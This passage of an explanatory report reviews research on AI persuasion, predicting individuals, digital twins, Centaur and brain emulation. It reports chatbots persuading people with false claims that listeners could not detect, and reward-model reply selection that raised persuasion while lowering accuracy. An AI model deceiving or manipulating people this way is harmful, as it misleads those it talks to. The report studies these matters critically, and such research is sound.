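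*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) correctly says that the 81.2% comes from a comparison with persuaders who had no personal data, but omits that they were human. The figure therefore combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the information. GPT-4 without the information had no reliable advantage over the human debaters, which suggests that the information helped, but each comparison involved only about 300 people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of models with human persuaders and found almost no average difference. Only one of the 12, the comparison that produced the 81.2%, involved personalisation.

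Other positive results come from asking people how persuasive a message *seems*. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, people rated political adverts slightly more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality. The study estimates that matching would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000, but it counts people as persuaded if they rate the advert above the middle of a five-point scale. Like the smokers' ratings described earlier, these ratings do not show that anyone changed their mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) similarly reports experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's style affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

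Personal data can also help a campaign choose whom to contact, which does not require finding a different argument for each person. The benefit may not show up in average effects. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on voting but did affect particular groups.

These experiments measure how much persuaders gain from the profiles they have now, which are mostly demographics and a few political facts. None gave the persuader a long record of the person's reactions to earlier arguments. The small gains are good evidence that present-day tailoring adds little, but they don't rule out a larger benefit from much better prediction.

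### Training a model to choose replies

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores a chatbot's possible replies, to predict persuasion. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to estimate, from the conversation so far, how much the listener's belief would change. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

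Selecting replies in this way made open-source chatbots 2.32 points more persuasive. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, similar to the effect of a version of GPT-4o, which is much larger. The gain averaged only 0.63 points for the most advanced models. If σ in the formula now stands for how much the drafts differ in persuasiveness, a smaller σ would mean a smaller gain. Hackenburg and colleagues think the advanced models may write such consistent replies that choosing among them makes little difference.

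The scoring model learned from the reactions of thousands of other people, and adding personal data about the listener did not help much. In the open-source models, it also lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points.

### Using many arguments instead of the right one

A chatbot may not need to predict which argument suits the nurse if it can give her all of them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared advanced models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The researchers had instructed the models to provide information.

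The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

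A longer list of claims may be more persuasive because it is more likely to include the one that matters to the listener. In that case, volume would substitute for prediction. The campaigner would not need to know whether paperwork or child poverty matters more to the nurse, because his chatbot could mention both and 30 other things. But Hackenburg and colleagues say their data fit two other explanations equally well. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

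False claims seemed to work as well as true ones, and people were largely unable to tell which persuaders had made things up.

In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, and a busy person who wasn't being paid might not read past the first message.

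### Persuading without working out what the listener thinks

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that persuades people also works out what they know and want, and plans accordingly. It uses a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

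The researchers designed the game so that telling the target everything fails. The target initially prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want, and would switch to another unwanted proposal if it learned all four missing facts. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts. The persuader therefore has to work out what the target values and what it already knows, and reveal only the useful facts.

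In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3 did very well when the researchers told it what the target knew and valued. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions.

When people played the target, by contrast, o3 was more successful than human persuaders, whether the targets acted out assigned values or used their own. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people through rhetoric without planning around their state of mind.

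The experiment's findings concern one model, and newer ones may be better at asking the right questions. Information about the listener may still be useful, since o3's advantage over human persuaders was statistically clear only when the researchers had given it that information. But the experiment is good evidence that a model's success at persuading people does not by itself show that it can predict them.

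### Adapting during the conversation

A chatbot receives each of the nurse's replies before it chooses its next argument, so it can answer her objections without having seen her profile. This may be one reason personal information added so little to persuasion in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where participants could explain their views during the conversation.

It is less clear how much of the benefit of conversation comes from adapting to the person. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more, but a conversation also has room for far more claims. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, six-turn conversations were no more persuasive than a single message. A fair test would give two groups the same number of claims and let the chatbot adapt to only one group.

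The campaigner can adapt without collecting data beforehand. The main limitation is that the nurse has to be willing to talk. A profile would be more useful for a letter or an advert, where he gets only one attempt.

### Optimising for a simulated person

Someone who uses a model to find the most persuasive of many messages is likely to overestimate the effect of the one they pick. Suppose ten messages differ in their true effects with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a test measures each effect with a random error of 2 points. The message that scores highest will appear about 3.4 points better than average. But true differences make up only a fifth of the variance in the results, so its real advantage will be about 0.7 points.

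This can also happen in tests on people. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors early in the COVID-19 pandemic* reports three studies of four health messages that had looked promising in pre-tests. One message beat a standard public health message in one study, but not in a nearly identical study about two weeks later. None of the four was consistently better than the standard message across the three studies.

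A simulated target makes the problem harder to fix. Testing on more people reduces random error, but a simulated target makes the same mistakes every time, such as being persuaded by mere repetition. The more messages a campaigner tries, the more likely he is to find one that exploits those mistakes. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites tests in which models were good at writing persuasive text but notably weak at simulating how persuasion works.

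Simulations are safer for narrowing down a long list of arguments. The campaigner could use one to discard the weak arguments, then test the few that remain on real people, which would also show how large the effects are.

### Beneficial uses

Better prediction could help public health agencies as well as manipulators, because both have to choose between messages. An agency might use a model to choose which vaccination messages to test, or which advice to send to a smoker who is trying to quit. Charities could raise more money, and researchers could avoid experiments that are too small to detect an effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents, and might leave citizens better informed if the claims are accurate.

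A request to rank messages does not show whether the user wants to help or do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people *less* willing to be vaccinated against Covid. As Bickley notes, a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone pick the most effective ones from a list, so safeguards would also have to cover ranking and targeting.

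### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

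The distortion can be the system's purpose or its effect, so a regulator does not have to prove intent. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

Neither ban depends on how accurately a system predicts people. The campaigner is probably not breaking this law if he uses a profile to choose a true claim about paperwork for the nurse, although the data-protection and advertising rules described earlier still apply. A chatbot that invents facts to talk an indebted man into a ruinous loan would probably be illegal. It is less clear how the law treats a chatbot that makes dozens of claims about a basic income, some of them false, and moves the nurse's opinion by a few points. The false claims may count as deceptive, but it would be hard to show that they caused significant harm.

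A milder remedy would be to warn people when a message targets them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on political adverts tailored to people's personalities. In three studies, the tailored adverts remained more persuasive than other adverts even when people saw the warning.

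## Whether a model that predicts answers reproduces the thinking behind them

A model can predict a person's answers without reaching them in the way the person does. Suppose a nurse has rejected ten arguments for a basic income, and two models predicted all ten rejections. Model A contains only the rule that she rejects every argument for the policy. Model B contains her reason, which is that each argument was for a version that would take money from hospitals. A campaigner now plans to offer her a new argument, for a version funded by a land tax. Model A predicts another rejection, while Model B predicts that she will consider it. Because both models were right about the first ten arguments, the campaigner can't use those results to decide which prediction to trust.

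Model A matches her answers, and Model B also reproduces part of the process behind them. Model B has to respond to the things she responds to, but it does not have to copy the workings of her brain, as a brain emulation would. Either model is good enough for arguments like the first ten.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of matching outputs in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the idea, inspired by Alan Turing's test, that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible typed conversation. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The programmers could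 give the machine a consistent character by writing its lines as a particular person, such as Block's aunt, would say them.

A machine like this built to imitate the nurse would give her exact reply to anything the campaigner typed, even though it only searches a list. The programmers would have done any thinking earlier, when they made the list. Block concluded that whether something thinks depends on how it produces its answers, not only on what the answers are.

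One reply is that the table would be too large to build. Suppose ten words could sensibly come next at every point in a message. A 20-word message then has 10²⁰ possible versions, and a campaigner who sends four such messages can produce 10⁸⁰ different conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of objection in 1985. In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber made it more exact, arguing that if a machine of realistic size can keep up a sensible conversation, it can't be doing so from a table.

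Block had anticipated the objection. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a machine that is possible only in principle is enough to refute a definition. Such a machine doesn't weaken the evidence we get from real machines, so both sides can be right.

A complete table of the nurse's responses would meet the campaigner's needs whether or not the table thinks, but he can only fill in the entries for arguments the nurse has already heard.

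### Does compression force a model to think alike?

A language model cannot store a reply to every possible prompt, so it has to rely on patterns that apply to many cases. In this sense it compresses its training data. Some researchers argue that a model trained on enough human answers must therefore share some structure with the people who gave them, because the most compact way to account for the answers is to represent what produced them.

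There is some evidence from simpler settings that a model trained to predict answers can also represent what determines them. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The network's internal activity contained a record of which pieces were where, although it had never received a picture of a board. When the researchers altered this record, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

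But Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained similar networks on taxi journeys in New York and found that they could predict well even though their implied map of the city was wrong. The networks nearly always chose turns that were possible, yet their choices implied a map with streets that don't exist. They navigated much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours. A model that predicts a person's responses might fail in a similar way on an argument that nobody has made before.

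Compression favours the rule that is easiest for the network to implement, which may not be easy for a person. A large model can easily store the number of African countries, but has trouble answering like someone who doesn't know it. This is one reason digital twins give hyper-rational answers.

The compression argument is also weaker for one person than for people in general. Billions of sentences may push a model towards the structure that most people share, but the nurse's record is tiny by comparison, and many different rules would fit it.

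### An imitation of Daniel Dennett

Dennett later became the target person in an early test of this kind. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on a large body of his writings. They asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, including whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. They kept four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones, then asked people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

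Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. If an expert either recognised the right answer or guessed at random, they recognised it in about 39% of cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.51). Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary research participants did little better than guessing.

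This was impressive for a model from 2020, but the experts were judging which answer sounded most like Dennett. Four answers could all sound like him and still contradict each other. He had written about these subjects for decades, so the model could draw on his published positions. A test of whether the model reproduced his reasoning would have given both of them the same new objection and compared the concessions in their replies.

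Few target persons leave behind shelves of their own arguments, so the nurse would be much harder to imitate even at this level.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published by Binz, Akata and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, presents Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to predict human choices in general. The researchers collected records of 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, in a dataset called Psych-101. Participants did tasks such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, remembering letters, or picking the odd one out of three objects. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as plain text and marked the choices.

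They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of added values, equal to 0.15% of its size. They scored only the model's predictions of people's choices, so training did not push it to learn the wording of the instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

The main score was the negative log-likelihood:

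score = −average of ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose, so lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the person's choice, and a score of 0.56 corresponds to 57%. The table compares Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with models that psychologists designed for the particular task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
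|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new background story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar type of task with a new structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments where the researchers could compare them. Of the unfamiliar experiments, one changed the story by replacing spaceships with magic carpets, and another changed the structure by offering people three options instead of two.

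Centaur's result for logical reasoning is less impressive than it looks. The questions came from a law school admission test whose questions normally have five options. If these did too, giving every option a 20% chance would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

In the main tests, Centaur received each participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Binz and colleagues therefore also let it continue from its own choices, which is closer to simulating a whole conversation. In a slot-machine task it earned about as many points as people did (54.1 compared with 52.8), and in another task its runs showed a mix of strategies similar to the participants'. These results compare populations and do not show that a particular run matched a particular person.

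### Comparing Centaur with brain scans

Binz and colleagues also used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in one of the tasks. For each person and brain region, they fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from Centaur's internal values. These predictions correlated more strongly with the measured activity than did predictions from Llama's internal values, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In scans of five people reading sentences, the correlation was on average only 0.007 higher for Centaur than for Llama.

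Training on choices apparently made the model's internal values more informative about brain activity. But this is weak evidence that the model and the brain do the same thing, because any two systems that keep track of recent winnings would correlate in this way, whatever they do with the information. The *Nature* paper showed that Centaur's internal values were useful predictors, but researchers still have to link its computations to mechanisms in the brain. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) identifies this step as the central challenge for such models.

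### The dispute over Centaur

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests of Centaur were not severe, meaning that a model could pass them without working as people do. They also argue that Centaur lacks basic human limits, and that even a model that behaved like a person would not explain how people think.

The second objection is the easiest to check. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Science* magazine reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven.

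Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was picking up patterns in the sequence of choices without understanding the task. They took four tasks where it had done especially well and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still did better on two. It did best with the original text, so it was using at least some of the content.

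These results are less damaging than they seem, because earlier choices are legitimate evidence. Someone who has pressed the same key ten times will probably press it again, and if a transcript shows a participant ignoring an order to choose J, a good predictor should expect them to keep ignoring it. But a predictor that relies mainly on such patterns would be no help with a new argument, where the nurse has made no earlier choices.

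Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more thorough check on 14 smaller models they had trained on the same data. They kept each participant's choices and the layout of the text but replaced what the participant saw and the feedback they received with generic words. By their measure, this destroyed 75.7% of the information the models had learned, and the predictions fell below chance. Choice patterns alone therefore can't account for the success of models of this kind, although Oh and Gobet did not run this test on Centaur.

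In the same study, all 14 specially trained models predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than any model without that training. On 18 new experiments, only three beat the best model without it. The small models were almost as good as the large ones on familiar experiments but clearly worse on new ones. So a model can use the content of a task and predict people well on it, but still transfer poorly to a different task.

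Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a theory and proposed examining its internal workings next. They also gave an example of how a predictor can help find a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of varying reliability. The researchers used a language model to generate the hypothesis that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. They turned this into a formula and examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the formula did not. In some of these, people had followed a reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that combined both considerations fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

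That example partly answers the third objection, since Centaur did lead the researchers to a better explanation. But a short formula and a network with 70 billion parameters fitted the same choices equally well, so we cannot tell from the fit alone which of them, if either, reaches those choices the way the participants did.

Musslick (2025) concludes that Centaur is not yet a reliable simulator of participants, but adds that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce the mechanism behind the behavior it predicts. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modeling how they fold. The campaigner could likewise use a model that doesn't reproduce the nurse's thinking, as long as it stayed accurate for new arguments.

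### Centaur as a digital twin

Centaur was one of the models that Peng and colleagues tried in place of GPT-4.1 in the Columbia mega-study, and it did worse. They suggest several possible reasons, including the older Llama model that Centaur is built on, the format of the records and the difference between their questions and Centaur's training data.

Another likely reason is that Psych-101 contains little information about who the participants were. Binz and colleagues acknowledge this and want to add details such as age, personality and social background. Centaur learned to predict someone's next choice from their earlier choices in the same task, whereas a twin has to predict an opinion of hiring algorithms from answers about quite different things. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) aims to train a model to predict a participant's behaviour in one task from their behaviour in another, which is closer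 to the twin's problem.

### Why agreement on past cases is not enough

Researchers often justify using a simulation where no human data exist by showing that it agrees with people in other studies. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it cannot guarantee correct results, however close the agreement.

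In a test on 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced a significant effect in up to 83% of the cases where the original studies had found none. The 81% is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because models that nearly always produce an effect will agree with most studies that found one.

A small error in the overall average can also hide larger errors within groups. Suppose a simulation overestimates nurses' support for a basic income by 5 points and underestimates teachers' support by 5. If there are equal numbers of each, the overall average is right, but the difference between the groups is off by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues therefore want researchers to show that the model has not seen the test material in training and that its errors do not distort the particular quantity they are estimating, both of which are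 difficult.

An alternative is statistical calibration. The researcher puts the same question to the model and a sample of real people, measures how their answers differ, and uses the difference to correct the simulated results. Under stated assumptions, this removes the bias from an estimated average or difference between groups. Hullman's *Validating language models as study participants* reports that the gain in existing demonstrations is equivalent to adding at most about 15% more participants, even when simulated answers far outnumber human ones.

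Like the campaigner's pilot study, calibration corrects the average but not the prediction for this particular nurse.

To test whether similar answers come from similar processes, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used six language models to build digital twins from the Twin-2K-500 records. They measured the twins' accuracy and how many of 16 known biases in judgment they reproduced. Accuracy differed little between models, from 67.8% to 72.0%, but the number of biases reproduced ranged from 5 to 11. DeepSeek V3-0324 was the most accurate and reproduced 7, while DeepSeek V4-Flash was slightly less accurate and reproduced 11.

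The campaigner would therefore have learned very little from an accuracy score about which twin shared people's habits of judgment. Five of the six sets of twins also reversed a human bias: people are more likely to continue with something if they have already spent money on it, but these twins were less likely to.

Zhang and Ma found a similar problem with personality questions. The twins' answers often grouped into the expected five traits, but more than half of the questions were more strongly or more weakly related to their trait than they are in people. A twin could therefore have the right overall score for anxiety, for example, even if its answers did not go together the way a person's do.

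### Looking for the same mistakes

Correct answers reveal little about how somebody reached them, because many methods lead to the same correct answer, but mistakes reveal more. For example, a child who says that 52 − 38 is 26 may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger one in each column (5 − 3 and 8 − 2). If so, she should also say that 71 − 45 is 34. A model that predicts both mistakes has probably represented her method, whereas one that predicts only that she will get half her sums wrong has not.

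The researcher has to allow for agreement by chance. If a person and a model are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

Centaur makes some of the same mistakes as people. In an experiment with economic games, participants guessed the choices of either human or artificial players, and they found the artificial players harder to predict. Centaur was also less accurate about artificial players (35%) than about humans (64%). But it can remember 256 digits, which shows that a model can share some human weaknesses and lack others.

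In a model of the nurse, the useful mistakes would be the ones she makes herself. If she regularly treats a single vivid case as stronger evidence than a large trial, the model should do the same on subjects it has no record of her discussing.

### Changing the premises

Another test is to change one fact that matters while leaving nearly all the wording alone. Someone who understands the argument should respond to the change, but a model that relies on the wording may not.

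Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did this with 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. An earlier set of 464 scenarios had become well known because GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. The table shows three of the rewritten scenarios, with average ratings from people and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Negative ratings mean the action was judged immoral.

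| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closing a lift before an elderly neighbour gets in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closing a lift before an elderly mosquito gets in | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information | −2.30 | −3.94 |
| Taking a wounded fighter's hand to get information | −1.16 | −2.59 |

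The model's rating changed when breaking a hand became taking it, but it rated the shave and the mosquito almost as harshly as the originals. Schröder and colleagues report that models, even Centaur, respond to such changes notably differently from people. Newer models may well handle these sentences correctly, since larger models often respond correctly to changed words where small ones fail. The method remains useful because researchers can always write new changes.

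A fair version of the test would also make the opposite change, rewording the whole sentence while keeping its meaning. Neither the person's answer nor the model's should then change much. Model A from the beginning of this section would pass this half of the test but fail the other, because its answer never changes.

Changing a fact about the *person* is less straightforward. Zhang and Ma warn that if a researcher tells a model that someone is 65, the model may respond as if she has also retired, with the health and income it associates with retirement. The researcher would then have changed several facts without realizing it. The campaigner could make the same mistake by asking how his simulated nurse would react if she were older.

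### Order and timing

If a model reproduces how someone combines arguments, its predictions should change with the order of the arguments as that person's responses do. In the earlier example of step-by-step adjustment, the same two arguments left the nurse at 0.416 in one order and 0.456 in the other. A model that predicted 0.436 for both orders would be off by only 0.02 each time but would miss the effect of order.

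Oh and Gobet rearranged the trials in two experiments. Their models' predictions hardly changed where each trial was independent of the others, but did change where a participant's earlier responses had determined what came next. The models therefore seem to use trial order where it matters, at least in familiar kinds of experiment.

To test whether a model reproduces the effect of argument order, a researcher could give half of a group the argument about paperwork before the objection about cost, give the other half the reverse, and compare the difference in their responses with the difference in the simulated responses. Testing an individual would take many pairs of similar arguments, because a person can't hear the same arguments for the first time in both orders. Language models also have order effects of their own, such as favouring whichever option comes first in a list, so only a match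 in direction and size across different situations would suggest that the human and simulated effects share a cause.

Response times provide further evidence, because people usually decide more slowly when they are uncertain. Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to estimate nearly four million response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation in those times, compared with 77% using the specialised models' uncertainty and 75% using Llama's. This shows that Centaur is uncertain about many of the same decisions as people, but not that it takes the same steps to reach them.

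Block's table could contain every human error, order effect and hesitation, so no result of this kind proves that a model shares a person's thinking. The evidence is strongest when the researcher chooses the altered arguments after training and the model predicts something a simpler rule would miss. For example, the nurse might accept the paperwork argument, then reject it on learning that the savings would come from closing her ward's night desk. A model that predicts both reactions, and that a colleague on another ward won't mind, has probably captured part of her reason.

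## What simulating a particular mind would require

A model that captures one of the nurse's reasons still contains very little of what goes on in her head. Brain emulation would be the opposite extreme from statistical prediction. Researchers would copy her brain, run the copy on a computer, tell it about the paperwork and see how it reacts. In principle, they would not need any record of how she had responded to earlier arguments.

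Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up the roadmap that people in this field still use. They treat the brain as a system whose state changes from moment to moment:

- next state = f(input, current state)
- output = g(current state)

A simulation, in this sense, only has to give the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs. An emulation's internal states must also follow each other as the brain's do. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. By this definition, the digital twins described earlier are simulations.

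### How much detail to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum states. The table gives their estimates for running a human brain in real time at five of these levels.

| What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| When each neuron fires, and the state of each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
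| Also voltages and electric currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Also the concentrations of about 100 chemicals | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| Every molecule | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ |

Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected one of the three middle rows to be enough. One participant, John Fiala, thought a model had to include at least the firing of single neurons, and probably the chemistry too, to capture what is specific to one person's brain.

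Since 2022, the fastest supercomputers have performed 10¹⁸ operations per second, so raw speed no longer rules out the second row. The third row requires 10,000 times that speed.

### Mapping the connections

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. To make a map of this wiring, called a connectome, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

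| Animal | Wiring mapped so far | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | All 302 neurons | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain, about 140,000 neurons | Nearly the whole brain, but without separating every neuron |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 1 million of 70 million neurons |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, with 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses | Around 100 neurons with one probe |

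The human sample is roughly a millionth of a brain, and its creators had fully checked only 104 of its cells when they released it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the images would take up at least 250,000 times as much space as the 8,000-terabyte model researchers hope to extract from them.

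The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, at which point mapping one person's brain would still cost around $100 billion.

### Recording the brain at work

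Researchers also need recordings of a living brain, both to set the model's unknown values and to test it. They have rarely recorded and mapped the same brain. The MICrONS project did both for the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. It recorded the activity of roughly 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched video clips, then sliced up and mapped the same piece of tissue. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, people had long thought a map of this kind impossible.

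Recording the activity of a living brain could remain harder than mapping preserved tissue. Preserved tissue can sit under a microscope for years, but a living brain scatters light and does not tolerate thousands of probes. In one study, surgeons recorded 596 neurons in eight patients, typically for 10 to 20 minutes each. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a human brain, and that researchers will instead have to use small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules.

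### Running the copy and checking it

Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues built one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion connections on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so simulating one minute of brain activity would take one to two hours. But they had no map of the connections between individual neurons in anyone's brain, so they estimated them from scans of much larger regions. The model therefore doesn't contain any person's memories.

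A researcher can check an emulation by comparing its activity with recordings not used to build it, by stimulating the same neurons in the emulation and the original brain, or by connecting the emulation to a body and comparing its behaviour with the original's. Researchers have not agreed on what result would count as a pass on any of these tests. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation of a particular individual must resemble the original brain more than any other brain.

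Researchers could map the nurse's synapses only after her death, when the campaigner could no longer persuade her. If they wanted to check the copy against her actual responses to arguments, they would have to record those responses while she was alive. They would then already have the data that a much cheaper statistical model needs.

### The fruit fly that was not quite uploaded

In March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when dust settles on it, and then eats. The company's chief executive described it as an upload. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a model based on little more than the fly's wiring map.

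Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, makes more modest claims. It does not repeat the 91% figure or report any measurement of how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matched a real fly's.

Eon built the demonstration by connecting an existing brain model to an existing virtual body. The brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, who showed that activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activates the neurons for feeding. The two run in a loop. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, a few of its output neurons steer the body, and the movement changes what the fly senses 15 milliseconds later.

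Much of the behaviour came from outside the brain model. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon used only a handful, such as two for turning and one for forward speed. The team set by hand how strongly each affected the body. The leg movements came from separate programs trained to imitate walking flies. The simulated fly had a visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

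Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed success criteria before anyone makes such claims.

*The digital sphinx*, published two weeks after the announcement, connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the link between them until the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents the result as a warning about using deep learning in this way. If a worm model can make a fly walk, realistic walking is poor evidence that a brain model is correct. Eon set its own link by hand instead of training it, so the experiment doesn't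 show that Eon's brain model contributed nothing.

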